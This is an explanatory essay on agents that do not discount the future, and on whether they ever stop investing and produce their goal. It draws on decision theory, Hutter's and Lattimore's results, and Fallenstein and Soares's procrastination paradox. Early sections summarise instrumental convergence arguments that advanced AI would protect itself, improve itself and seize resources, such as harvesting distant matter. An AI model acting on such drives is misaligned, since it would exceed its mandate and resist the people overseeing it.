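# Agents that do not discount the future: producing the goal, acquiring resources or refining a world model

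## The question and the terms it needs

A time-indifferent agent has a utility function that gives the same weight to a unit of its goal whenever that unit occurs. If the goal is gold, a bar in a million years counts for as much as a bar tomorrow. Economists have long studied plans with a discount rate of zero, and writers on artificial intelligence often imagine a machine with one fixed aim and no preference for achieving it sooner. The difficulty is that the agent can usually get more gold by preparing first, such as by opening a second mine or finding out where the ore lies. Once it has done that, the same reasoning applies again.

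A commenter on the forum LessWrong described a simple version of the problem in a discussion titled *Ethical dilemmas for paperclip maximizers*. A paperclip maximiser is an imaginary machine that values only paperclips. The commenter supposes that this one does not discount the future and knows for certain that the universe will never end. When it acquires resources, it can turn them into paperclips or use them to build better means of making paperclips, such as starships, or computers that design more efficient factories. The second use leads to more paperclips in the long run, so the machine chooses it. It makes the same choice every time, so it never makes a paperclip.

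This seems at odds with what most writers on the subject expect, which is that such a machine would seize and convert whatever it could reach. An early form of that expectation comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, whose paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would try to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources, unless something explicitly counteracted those tendencies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point as instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, because those means raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) lists better reasoning, better technology and more matter and energy among them. Both arguments explain why an agent would invest, but neither by itself establishes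 when it would stop investing and produce paperclips.

### What the agent maximises, and what it can do

A utility function assigns each possible outcome a real number for how desirable it is (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*), and the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. When the agent is unsure what will happen, it weights each number by the outcome's probability and maximises the expected value. The probabilities come from its world model, the representation of its environment that it uses to predict what its actions will do.

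For an agent with a long future, an outcome is a whole history, and utility is assigned to the history as a whole. *Aggregating utility across time* explains that the utility of a sequence of stages measures the agent's preference for that sequence over others, and need not be the sum of how much the agent likes each stage as it arrives. Adding up the stages is therefore a further assumption, though a natural one for gold or happiness, and most of the mathematics below relies on it. Jonsson (2017), in *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision problems*, states time-indifference exactly, as a condition on streams of rewards: if two streams differ only in that two entries have swapped places, the agent is indifferent between them.

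The agent's actions are either production or investment. Production, such as making gold, directly yields the goal quantity. Investment, such as acquiring resources or improving the world model, yields none of the goal now but raises later production. Equipment built as an investment can later become material for production. One participant in the LessWrong discussion remarked that a paperclip maximiser would build copies of itself only because copies help, and would take an inefficient copy apart for the metal.

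People who discuss the puzzle tend to confuse the question of whether the agent ever produces with the question of which kind of investment it chooses until then. An agent could spend ten thousand years only studying and then make gold at full speed, or it could acquire mines forever and never make any. We could therefore know when an agent stops investing without knowing what it invested in.

An agent has general reasons to seek both resources and knowledge. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, observes that an agent that gets resources sooner can use them for longer and keep rivals from taking them first. Efficiency gains are attractive for a similar reason, since the agent spends resources on the discovery only once and benefits for the rest of its existence. His rule for dividing resources among an agent's parts is that the last unit should add the same expected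 utility wherever it goes. Extending this rule to the choice between resources and knowledge implies that the agent should buy surveys rather than mines as long as the next survey adds more expected gold than a mine at the same price.

Bostrom gives the standard measure of the survey's worth, the value of information. This is the expected value of the agent's best decisions with the information minus that of its best decisions without it. Suppose ore lies in one of two valleys, with equal probability, and the agent has time to dig in only one. The right valley yields 100 bars and the wrong one none. Digging without a survey has an expected yield of 50 bars, and digging after a perfect survey yields 100, so the survey is worth 50 bars. If the agent would dig in the same valley whatever the result, the survey is worth nothing. In this idealised model, information never has negative value, but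 acquiring it can easily take more resources than it is worth. Bostrom's example of an organism that no longer benefits from thinking is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself and digests part of its own brain.

Each kind of investment can also support the other. Exploration finds both new resources and new facts. An agent might also take resources in order to improve its model. Bostrom suggests, for example, that an agent that cared only about a small region of space might still harvest distant matter, because it could use the surplus to build computers that work out better uses for the region.

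### Discounting, and the case against it

Discounting means giving a reward less weight the later it comes. Usually the agent multiplies the reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, once for each step of delay, so a reward $r$ after $t$ steps has a present value of $\gamma^t r$.

Suppose a workshop can cast 100 bars today, or 104 next year if its owner spends the year improving the furnace. An owner with a discount factor of 0.95 a year values next year's bars at 0.95 × 104 = 98.8 bars and casts today, while a time-indifferent owner waits. If the improvement raises next year's output to 110 bars instead, the discounted value is 104.5 and both owners wait. If the furnace can improve by a further 10% every year, the discounting owner never casts, like the paperclip machine, because each year of waiting multiplies the present value by 0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045 and waiting another year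 always looks better than casting.

Discounting, which forum readers readily propose as the cure, works only if the agent discounts faster than its opportunities grow. In the very long run, it may well do so. Another forum post, *Rationalists don’t care about the future*, argues that exponential discounting must eventually outweigh anything an agent gains by spreading through space. An agent that cannot travel faster than light reaches a volume that grows at most with the cube of time, and any fixed discount factor shrinks faster than a cube grows. The post lists exceptions, including knowledge that an agent can keep gaining forever at a sufficient rate. Bostrom cautions that a discounting agent would not stop expanding at some late date, because the present value of the resources needed to send one more probe shrinks by the same factor as the present value of what the probe will bring back.

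Whether an agent *should* discount is a separate question from whether discounting would get it to work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, rejects discount rates in what he calls pure preferences, meaning what an agent values for its own sake. He argues that the date of a benefit is no more relevant to its worth than the recipient's race. To him, valuing a poor family's clean water this year 5% more than a similar family's clean water next year is plain discrimination. He also calculates that, at 5% a year, sparing one person from torture today outweighs sparing 168 people a century from now, and saving one man from the stake in 1600 would have justified burning more than 1.2 billion people in 2008.

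He also criticizes the obvious substitutes. An agent with a fixed horizon of a thousand years would accept the destruction of the galaxy in year 1,001. An agent whose discount curve is not exponential can reverse its preferences as dates approach, so it might pay a dollar in 2008 to secure one option and another dollar in 2009 to undo the purchase.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers objected that people lend and borrow at 5%, which suggests that they care less about next year. Another objection was that an agent with a short horizon might behave well if the people it serves care about what comes after. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because Yudkowsky argues only against a pure preference for the present. He accepts that money or effort today can be worth more than the same amount later, because of inflation, because the agent could have invested it elsewhere, or because a catastrophe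 may destroy the resources or whoever was to enjoy them. An interest rate combines all of these reasons, so a lender who charges 5% may have no pure preference for the present.

An agent that does not discount the future can therefore act as if it were impatient. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter writing as a paperclip maximiser claims to have no intrinsic discount factor, but still prefers a clip that it can move to safety now to one that it expects to be able to move in ten years. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) draws a similar line between problems that contain a reason for discounting, such as a chance that the process stops at random, and problems in which the designer adds the discount factor.

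The risk of losing everything is a reason for the agent to make gold early, but opportunity cost is a reason to acquire resources early and, if they can multiply, to hold off on turning them into gold.

### What "the most gold" means

"Maximise gold" has at least three readings. The agent might want as much gold as possible to exist at some final date. It might want to have made as much as possible, whatever happens to it afterwards. Or it might count each bar for as long as it lasts. *Paperclip maximizer*, a LessWrong wiki entry edited by Yudkowsky and others, applies the last reading to paperclips. Utility there is proportional to the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe.

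In a universe that lasts 100 years, an agent might have three options. It can cast 10 bars at the start and keep them. It can invest for 60 years and then cast 20 bars. Or it can cast 10 bars at the start and then, every ten years up to year 90, melt them and cast them again (ignoring the time in the furnace).

| Plan | Bars at the final date | Bars ever made | Bar-years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cast 10 at once and keep them | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
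| Invest for 60 years, then cast 20 | 20 | 20 | 800 |
| Cast 10 at once, recast every decade | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

Only the bar-years reading rewards early production in itself. A bar cast in year $s$ of a universe that ends in year $T$ contributes $T - s$ bar-years, so each year of delay reduces its contribution by one. Investing first can still give a higher total. If the investment had taken 40 years instead of 60, the 20 bars would have contributed 1,200 bar-years, more than the early start. On the final-date reading, a bar cast in the last year counts as much as one cast in the first, so an agent that faces no risk has no reason to hurry. Counting bars ever made gives the agent a reason to keep the furnace running, since an idle decade means one fewer casting, but this goal is odd because an agent can serve it by destroying its own gold.

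The final-date reading also requires the universe to have a final date. For a universe without one, the commenter writing in character gives most weight to the number of paperclips once that number has more or less stopped changing, however far off that may be.

Gold at a date is a stock goal, one that counts what exists at some time. Happiness is a flow goal, one that adds up what occurs over time, because happy hours can't be stored and counted at the end. If $h(t)$ is the amount of happiness per year at time $t$, the agent maximises the sum of $h(t)$ over all years, and a year without happiness adds nothing. Measuring gold in bar-years makes it a flow goal too, since each bar then yields one unit for every year it exists. A bar does this without further effort, while a happy mind presumably needs energy and upkeep. An agent with a flow goal still does not discount the future, so it will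 give up a happy year now for two happy years later, but it loses any happiness it could have produced while waiting.

### Three senses of "finite"

Whether the puzzle arises also depends on what the agent believes about the universe, and "the universe is finite" may mean that time, matter and energy, or knowledge is finite. *The astronomical sacrifice dilemma*, a LessWrong post, is about the related worry of giving up today for ever vaster tomorrows. One respondent argues that there must be a last and largest tomorrow, because the accessible universe is finite and so is the time before heat death (the state in which no usable energy remains). The respondent also suggests, more practically, that the sacrifices may come in separate steps, with long gaps in which to enjoy the gains from one step before the next.

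The limits have different effects. If time is finite and the agent knows which year is the last, investing in that year is useless because there is no later production to increase. Any agent that wants gold, on any of the three readings, must start casting before then.

If matter and energy are finite but time is endless, the effect is weaker. Bostrom expects a colonising agent to spread until the accelerating expansion of the universe carries the remaining regions out of reach, after which it can acquire nothing more. But if its stored resources do not decay and it cares only about the eventual stock of bars, it can postpone casting bars by any finite number of years without loss. An agent that counts bar-years has a reason to start casting as soon as waiting gains it nothing more.

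If there were only finitely many things to learn, improvements in the world model would eventually end, but this would not limit how many resources the agent could acquire. In an intermediate case, the lessons never run out but their total benefit is limited. Suppose an agent starts with a yield of one bar per tonne of ore. If the first lesson adds half a bar per tonne, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, the agent can keep learning forever without its yield reaching two bars per tonne.

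### Comparing plans that never end

A plan that makes one bar a year forever and a plan that makes two both have an infinite total. Dewanto and Gallagher note that two infinite totals give no basis for comparison. Theorists have several ways to avoid this problem without discounting.

The average reward of a plan is its total reward divided by the time elapsed, taken in the limit of endless time:

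$$\lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T}{T}$$

The overtaking criterion compares running totals instead. Plan A beats plan B if A's running total is ahead of B's from some time on.

Suppose plan A makes one bar a year from the start, while plan B invests for ten years and then makes two bars a year. After $T$ years, A has made $T$ bars and B, once it is producing, has made $2(T - 10)$. They are level at year 20 and B leads from then on, so B is better by the overtaking criterion. B also has the higher long-run average reward, at two bars a year to A's one. Now suppose a third plan wastes a thousand years before making two bars a year. Once it is producing, it stays 1,980 bars behind B, so B is better by the overtaking criterion, but both plans have a long-run average of two bars a year. An agent that maximises average reward is therefore indifferent to any finite delay, which is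 a serious defect in a criterion for deciding when to start work.

The overtaking criterion has the opposite fault, because it sometimes leaves two reward streams unranked. Jonsson gives the example of (2, 0, 2, 0, …) and (c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …). With c equal to 1, the running totals are 2, 2, 4, 4, 6 for the first stream and 1, 3, 3, 5, 5 for the second. The lead alternates at every step, so neither stream stays ahead. Their average rewards are equal whatever the value of c. One compromise is to average the first stream's lead over time. This average is 1 − c, so the second stream ranks higher whenever c is above 1.

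These definitions allow a sharper version of the forum puzzle. Suppose every additional ten years of investment adds one gold bar a year to all later production. Investing for ten years overtakes not investing, twenty years overtakes ten, thirty overtakes twenty, and the average reward rises each time. Any plan that eventually produces gold is therefore worse than one that invests for ten years longer. Investing forever produces no gold and is worse than all of them. An optimal policy is a rule for acting that no other available rule beats, so this problem has no optimal policy.

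## A single reward that grows with waiting

A problem can lack an optimal policy even when the agent has only one thing to make and can get at most one unit of reward for it. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006), by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, gives an example with two actions, a and b. The agent receives nothing while it chooses a. The first time it chooses b, at step $k$, it receives a reward of $(k-1)/k$, and nothing after that.

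The reward is 0 if the agent takes it at step 1, 1/2 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.999 at step 1,000, and it keeps rising without ever reaching 1. The agent could be a goldsmith who has one lump of ore and one chance to cast it, and who gets a better yield with more preparation. Hutter does not specify why the reward grows. The goldsmith might be collecting better tools or learning more about the ore, so the example concerns whether an agent ever produces and leaves open how it prepares.

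Suppose the agent knows it will live for exactly $m$ steps. Waiting increases the reward, so its best policy is to choose a until the last step and then choose b. With a lifetime of 10 steps it gets 0.9, and with a lifetime of 1,000 it gets 0.999. As the lifetime grows without limit, the best time to choose b gets later without limit. Hutter concludes that the agent that maximises reward over an endless life always chooses a. It gets nothing, although it could have got a reward as close to 1 as it liked.

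He sums this up by saying that immortal agents are lazy. The word fits only loosely, because b takes no more effort than a. A mortal agent postpones just as readily but, unlike an immortal one, it has a last step, at which postponing again would lose it the whole reward.

### Why the best policies approach the worst one

Hutter offers the example as an objection to maximising undiscounted reward, and he is right that something goes wrong. But "always choose a" results from a particular method of finding a policy, which is to solve the problem for $m$ steps and then let $m$ grow. Call the solution for $m$ steps "wait until $m$". At any given step, such as step 500, every policy with a larger $m$ chooses a. In that sense the policies converge on never acting. Their rewards (1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on) converge on 1, while the reward for never acting is 0.

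A limit of optimal policies therefore need not be optimal. Here the limit yields nothing, so it ties with choosing b at step 1 as the worst policy available. "Wait until 1,000" is not optimal for an endless life either, because "wait until 1,001" yields more. No optimal policy exists, because waiting one step longer always yields more.

*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (2014), a paper on decision theory, calls this kind of problem discontinuity at infinity. Each choice in a sequence looks rational, but the sequence converges on a choice with much lower utility than it was approaching. The paper compares this to having intransitive preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can make a series of trades that each look like an improvement and end up poorer. Each postponement improves the goldsmith's plan, but the plan it ends up following is worse than almost any it gave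 up.

Neither of the undiscounted criteria from the previous section determines when the agent should act. Every policy has an average reward of zero, because a single reward is averaged over infinite time, so an agent that maximises the average is indifferent between acting and never acting. Under the overtaking criterion, acting at any date after step 1 is better than never acting, but a later date is always better than an earlier one, so no date is best.

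Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, show that an optimal policy exists if the agent has finitely many actions and possible observations, and the expected reward still to come approaches zero as time passes. Their proof uses the fact that two policies that agree for the first $t$ steps can differ in value only through later rewards. If little reward remains after step $t$, policies that agree for a long time have nearly the same value. The value then can't drop suddenly in the limit, and a maximum exists. In Hutter's example, by contrast, "wait until 1,000" and "never act" agree for 999 steps but still differ in value by 0.999.

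Lattimore and Hutter apply the second condition to each policy separately. Hutter's example satisfies it because any single policy either collects the reward at some step, after which nothing remains, or never collects it. The proof needs the stronger condition that there is a step after which little reward remains, whatever the policy. Discounting with a fixed factor below 1 ensures this when rewards have an upper limit. Hutter's example fails the stronger condition because an undiscounted agent that is still waiting can always collect nearly a whole unit of reward.

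### What a maximiser does when there is no maximum

Expected utility theory ranks the goldsmith's later dates above earlier ones and puts "never" last. But the goldsmith cannot choose the option with the highest expected utility, because every date is followed by a better one. To predict what the agent will do, we therefore need to know how it chooses, as well as its utility function and beliefs.

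Suppose that at each step the agent compares choosing b now with choosing b at the next step. At step $k$, waiting one more step raises the reward by

$$\frac{k}{k+1}-\frac{k-1}{k}=\frac{1}{k(k+1)}$$

If the reward for stopping at step n is 1 − 1/n, waiting one more step adds 1/110 at step 10 and about a millionth at step 1,000. The gain is always positive, so the agent waits forever. Another agent with the same utility function might compare the first thousand steps and commit to stopping at the best one. It would get a reward of 0.999.

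Each of the first agent's comparisons falsely assumes that it will choose b at the next step. Predicting its own choices more carefully does not solve the problem. If it predicts that it will never choose b, then from step 2 onwards it does better to choose b at once, which makes the prediction false. If it predicts that it will choose b at some fixed step, such as step 1,000, it needs a reason not to wait one more step when the time comes. The only good reason would be that it would otherwise never act, but that reason fails because at step 1,001 choosing b would again be better than never acting.

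The agent can also end up with a net loss. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes an agent with a growing reservoir that it can tap at any time. An agent with an infinite horizon never taps it and keeps sacrificing utility to maintain it. The paper also considers the St Petersburg game, a gamble whose expected payout is infinite. The agent's winnings are always finite, so after each game it will give them up and pay a fee to play again.

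### Wine, trusts and an open question

The philosopher John Pollock published a short version of the puzzle in *Noûs* in 1983, which Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints. Pollock imagines a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving forever, and asks when to drink it. A mortal owner can drink it on the last day that seems safe, but an immortal owner is in the goldsmith's position and never drinks it.

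Cliff Landesman's *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?* (1995) raises the problem for a fund that can do more good the longer it grows. At 5% a year after inflation, a fund doubles in about 14 years. If the cost of helping someone stays the same, trustees who give equal weight to present and future people can help twice as many by waiting 14 years. If the trust can last forever, the same reasoning applies again after each wait, and they may never help anyone.

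The goldsmith in Hutter's example can never get more than one unit, so after a long wait it has very little left to gain. The trust's fund grows by reinvestment and has no such limit, and the amount the trustees give up by spending gets larger every year.

A LessWrong user asked about a general version of the problem. An agent picks a number $t$ above 0 and no greater than 1. Its utility is $t$, unless $t$ is exactly 1, in which case its utility is 0. For any number below 1, there is a better one that is also below 1, so no choice is best. In Hutter's example, the agent can choose only from 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and never taking the reward corresponds to choosing 1.

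One answer was that the real world contains no infinities, so finding the actual limit on the resource would remove the problem. This works for an agent that knows its limit, which is Hutter's agent with a lifetime of $m$. It does not help an agent that believes its time is endless, because an agent plans with its world model even if the model is wrong.

Another answer came from economics, where each additional unit of a good usually benefits people less and costs more. A penalty for waiting does produce a best date. If the goldsmith lost 0.001 units for each step it waited, it would act at step 32, the first step at which the gain from waiting falls below the loss. But the original problem has no such penalty, so adding one changes the agent's goal unless waiting really does cause a loss.

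A more ingenious suggestion was to choose a computer program that will run for an extremely long time before it halts, and to spend the resource when it does. Among the programs of a given length that eventually halt, one takes the longest, so an agent with limited memory can only specify delays up to some maximum. No general method can establish which programs halt, so the agent would have to guess, and a wrong guess could leave it waiting forever.

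The person who asked the question also considered that there may be no problem to solve, because whatever the agent does shows what its utility function really was. On this view, a goldsmith that waits forever must have wanted to wait. That makes the theory consistent with any behaviour, so it can't be used to predict whether an agent that wants gold will make any.

### Accepting less than the best, or committing to a date

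The reward in Hutter's example has a ceiling, so the agent can settle for a policy whose reward is within a small margin of that ceiling. Waiting beyond step $k$ can add at most $1/k$, which means an agent that accepts a margin of 0.01 acts at step 100 and gets 0.99. It has no reason to change its plan on the way, since under this rule it waits at every step before 100 and acts at step 100.

The drawback is that the utility function does not determine the margin. An agent that cares only about the reward would do better with a margin of 0.001, and better still with 0.0001, so choosing a margin raises the original problem again. Someone else has to set it, or it has to follow from a limit on what the agent can compute. The trustees can't use this remedy even if someone gives them a margin, because whatever date they choose, there is no limit to how much more they could gain by waiting longer.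 Lattimore and Hutter note that without their condition on future reward, even near-optimal policies may not exist.

Alternatively, the agent could bind itself to a date. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) discusses this remedy in several puzzles about infinity, including Satan's apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. She enjoys every piece, but if she takes infinitely many, God expels her from Eden. Taking any one piece is better for her than leaving it, whatever she does with the others, so she takes them all. If she could bind herself in advance to a large finite number, she would get plenty of apple and stay in Eden.

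Arntzenius and his co-authors defend standard decision theory by arguing that the disaster strikes only agents that can't bind themselves, which they don't count against a decision rule. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) replies that this claim has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting it.

Whether the rule or the agent is at fault matters little for predicting what the agent will do. A goldsmith that can't bind itself gets nothing either way. One that can bind itself will keep to the date it picks, but no date is best, because there is always a better one after it. Step 1,001, for example, is better than step 1,000. Lacking a best date is a much smaller problem than never acting, since any late date yields nearly the whole unit.

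### Discounting by a fixed factor

Lattimore and Hutter use a slightly different version of the example to study discounting. The agent gets 1/2 if it collects at once, 2/3 after waiting one step, 3/4 after two, and $(t+1)/(t+2)$ after $t$ steps. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the present value of collecting after $t$ steps is

$$\gamma^t\,\frac{t+1}{t+2}$$

Waiting one more step is worthwhile if $\gamma\,(t+2)/(t+3)$ is greater than $(t+1)/(t+2)$. This simplifies to

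$$(t+2)^2 < \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.999$ the right-hand side is 1,000. At $t = 29$ the left-hand side is 31², or 961, so the agent waits. At $t = 30$ it is 32², or 1,024, so the agent collects.

| Steps waited | Reward | Present value with $\gamma = 0.999$ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.917 | 0.908 |
| 30 | 0.969 | 0.940 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.896 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.367 |

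With discounting, the agent has an optimal policy that leads it to make the gold, and it gives up only about 3% of a unit by following it. But discounting changes the agent's goal, and the discount factor alone determines how long the agent waits. It waits 2 steps with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 315 with $\gamma = 0.99999$. The wait grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, which is its value for an agent that is indifferent to time.

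Hutter also argues that using a discount factor does not spare the designer from choosing a horizon, because the factor implies one. He defines the effective horizon as the number of steps after which the total weight on future rewards has halved. It is about 14 steps for $\gamma = 0.95$ and about 693 for $\gamma = 0.999$. For any such horizon, some task requires a longer one. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

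The short horizon also affects how much an agent learns. Hutter points to results on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. For any discount factor below 1, an agent that plans optimally by its own standards can end up playing an inferior machine forever, because finding the better one takes time and discounting reduces the value of the later gains. A discounting agent can therefore stop improving its world model too early, while an agent that does not discount may keep improving its model forever.

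### Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

Lattimore and Hutter show that an agent can fail completely even if it avoids the problem of an endless future by considering only the next few steps and counting each of them fully. Their agent counts the reward at the current step and the next one. At the start it can have 1/2 now or 2/3 at the next step, so it waits, intending to collect then. At the next step it can have 2/3 now or 3/4 one step later, so it waits again. Because the reward keeps growing this way, the agent never collects it and gets zero.

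A longer window would not help, because an agent that looks a thousand steps ahead always plans to collect at the end of its window, and that end moves forward with each step. Only an agent that ignores everything beyond the present step collects, and it gets 1/2. A fixed final date, such as step 1,000, avoids this problem, but the designer then has to know how long the agent will last.

Such an agent is time-inconsistent, meaning that it makes a plan and later abandons it even though nothing unexpected has happened. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a set of weights avoids this exactly when, if the agent reconsiders at a later step, the weights it gives to the remaining steps are the original weights multiplied by a single constant. The ratio between the weights of any two future dates then never changes, so the agent's preferences between them don't change either. If the weights depend only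 on how far off a reward is, only a fixed discount factor satisfies the condition, a result that goes back to the economist Robert Strotz in 1955.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) describes a similar failure in an agent that values both work and play. The agent most wants to play today and work every day after that. The next day it has the same preference, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the outcome it ranked last. To follow its preferred plan, the agent would have to remember that it has already played.

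*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) reports the same behaviour in a simulation. At every step, the agent could take a reward of 4 or continue along a six-step route to a reward of 1,000. Over 200 steps, an agent that always followed the long route earned 33,000, and one that always took the small reward earned 792. The paper also tests hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight of a reward falls steeply at first and more slowly later. With one setting, the agent planned at every step to take the small reward now and start on the long route next, so it never started and earned 792.

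An agent that knows it will change its mind can do somewhat better by treating its later selves as other players in a game. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the agent with the two-step window has two stable arrangements, since it would collect either at every odd-numbered step or at every even-numbered step. The agent prefers to wait if it will collect at the next step, and otherwise collects now. The first self prefers the even-numbered arrangement, so the agent collects 2/3 at step 2, which is better than nothing but well short of 1. This approach also requires the agent to know exactly how its preferences will change. In other problems, different arrangements may be better for different selves, with no agreed way to choose between them.

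Looking only a few steps ahead is often harmless in practice. Game-playing programs commonly search to a fixed depth, and Lattimore and Hutter suspect that they seldom procrastinate because few games have rewards like these. A limited window also does little harm if the agent discounts consistently and the window is long enough that rewards beyond it carry little weight. In the example, even a two-step window is enough for an agent with $\gamma = 0.999$. It compares collecting now with collecting at the next step, and once it has waited 30 steps, collecting now is better.

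### Weights that make an agent more farsighted with age

Hutter's own proposal keeps the agent consistent without giving it a fixed horizon. He attaches the weights to dates instead of delays, so that the reward at step $k$ always has a weight of, for example,

$$\gamma_k=\frac{1}{k(k+1)}$$

The weights from step $k$ onwards add up to $1/k$. Half of that total lies before step $2k$, so the agent's effective horizon equals its age. At step 1,000, for example, it looks about 1,000 steps ahead. Hutter compares this to people, who at age $k$ seldom plan for more than the next $k$ years. The simpler weights $1/k^2$ behave almost the same way. An agent with weights of this type became more farsighted as it aged in simulations by Lamont and colleagues.

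These weights also address the slot machine problem. Hutter reports that an agent using them eventually performs as well as one that knew the environment from the start, in a large class of environments that includes bandit problems.

They do less well with a single reward that grows with waiting. If the agent faces Hutter's original example from its first step, choosing b at step 2 has a weighted value of 1/6 × 1/2, or 1/12. Choosing b at step 3 has a value of 1/12 × 2/3, or 1/18, and later steps are worth still less. The agent therefore uses its only chance at step 2, before it would have become more patient, and gets half a unit.

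An older agent gets more from the same offer because it waits longer. If it has already lived for 1,000 steps when the offer begins, it waits until the offer's 23rd step and gets 22/23, or about 0.957. If it has lived for a million steps, it waits until the 708th step and gets about 0.9986. Two goldsmiths with the same ore, tools and goal would cast their gold at different times because one is older, which is hard to justify if all that matters is the amount of gold.

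Hutter also proves that if the weights never increase from one step to the next, the long-run average reward equals the limit of the agent's discounted future value, whenever both limits exist. This seems to bring his agent closer to a time-indifferent one, but it doesn't help decide when to choose b in his example, because both limits are zero whether the agent chooses b at step 2, at step 1,000 or never.

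## A button that can be pressed on any day

An agent can fail to act even when waiting gains it nothing. Suppose a gold maximiser cares only about how much gold it eventually has, and further investment would not increase that amount. As long as its ore keeps, casting it tomorrow gives the same result as casting it today, so the agent has no reason to start today.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study a simple case of this kind. The two worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. Their agent wants a certain button pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces exactly the same choice at the next step, with the same program. The agent reasons as follows:

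1. If it waits today, then tomorrow it will either press the button or wait again.
2. If it presses tomorrow, it achieves the goal.
3. If it waits tomorrow, it will do so only because it has found a valid argument that a press will still come later.
4. A press therefore comes in either case, so waiting today does no harm.

The agent runs the same program every day, so it will accept the same argument for waiting tomorrow as it does today. It therefore never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

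Pressing the button on any day, whether day 1 or day 1,000, gives full utility, and never pressing it gives none. This problem therefore has infinitely many optimal policies, whereas the goldsmith's problem in the previous section had none. If the agent never presses the button, the fault must lie in how it reasons about its later self.

### What the agent assumes about its own proofs

To make the argument precise, Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that acts on formal proofs. It has a default action and a component that suggests alternatives. The component must supply a proof that each suggestion has at least as high an expected utility as the default. The agent checks the proof and follows the suggestion if the proof is valid. In the button problem, the default is to press, which is worth 1, and the suggestion is to wait.

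The component must prove that waiting is worth at least 1. Tomorrow the agent will either press, which is worth 1, or wait because it has a valid proof that waiting is worth at least 1. In the second case, today's agent must infer from the existence of that proof that the proven statement is true. It can do this if it assumes that whatever its proof system proves is true. This assumption seems harmless, since anyone who relies on a proof system presumably believes what it proves.

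A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 explains why the assumption is dangerous. If a proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. A system that can prove this conditional for every statement can therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem leads to the same result. Proving "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then it is true" amounts to proving that 0 = 1 has no proof, and so that the system is consistent. No consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

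In the button problem, the statement is "if the agent waits, a press will come later". The agent trusts that this statement is true if it has a proof, so by Löb's theorem it has one. That proof does not depend on the agent pressing the button on any particular day. An ordinary proof by induction starts from an established first case. Here, that case would be a day on which the agent actually presses the button, from which it could reason back to today, but there is no such day.

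Fallenstein and Soares do not expect real AI systems to reason about the physical world by formal proof. They think a system might use proofs to check the source code of its next version, where it would want very high confidence. Either way, the informal argument requires only enough trust in a successor's reasoning. They report that a system designed to use probabilities instead of proofs ran into almost the same paradox.

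### How to trust a successor and still press the button

One way to avoid this problem is to give the agent less trust in its own reasoning. Suppose it reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If ZFC is consistent, as mathematicians generally assume, it cannot prove its own consistency, so the agent cannot complete the proof that waiting is safe. It therefore presses the button by default.

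The drawback is that the agent cannot approve a successor that uses the same proof system, even when the change is obviously safe. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle. It is a serious problem for an agent that refines its world model, since it may need to rewrite itself to do so. Their paper *Vingean Reflection* describes the wider task as making an agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable even if they are far more intelligent than it is. An agent can't work out every decision of a smarter successor in advance, so it needs some general reason to trust the successor, but too much trust brings back the paradox.

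One compromise is to give each successor a weaker proof system. System 0 is ZFC. System 1 adds the assumption that whatever system 0 proves is true, system 2 adds the same assumption about system 1, and so on. An agent that uses system 7 can trust a successor that uses system 6. This also solves the button problem, because the agent can wait at most seven times before it reaches system 0 and presses the button. But the agent can justify only seven rewrites this way, which Fallenstein and Soares consider unsatisfactory. An agent that hoped to improve itself for a billion years would have to start with a very large number, and its goal does not determine which number.

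The argument lacks a fixed day on which the agent must press, and a deadline supplies one. If a press counts only up to day 1,000, an agent that has not yet pressed must do so on that day. It can therefore wait safely on day 999 or any earlier day. However, the deadline changes the goal, and the agent can still leave everything to the last day.

A small preference for earlier pressing also changes the goal, but it gets the agent to act at once. Suppose a press loses 0.1% of its value for each day of delay. Pressing today is worth 1, and waiting is worth at most 0.999. The old argument now shows only that waiting is worth at least 0.999, which is not enough to replace the default. Any such preference works, however slight, because waiting brings no gain to offset it. But it does not repair a proof system that can prove its own soundness. Such a system can prove anything, including that waiting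 is better.

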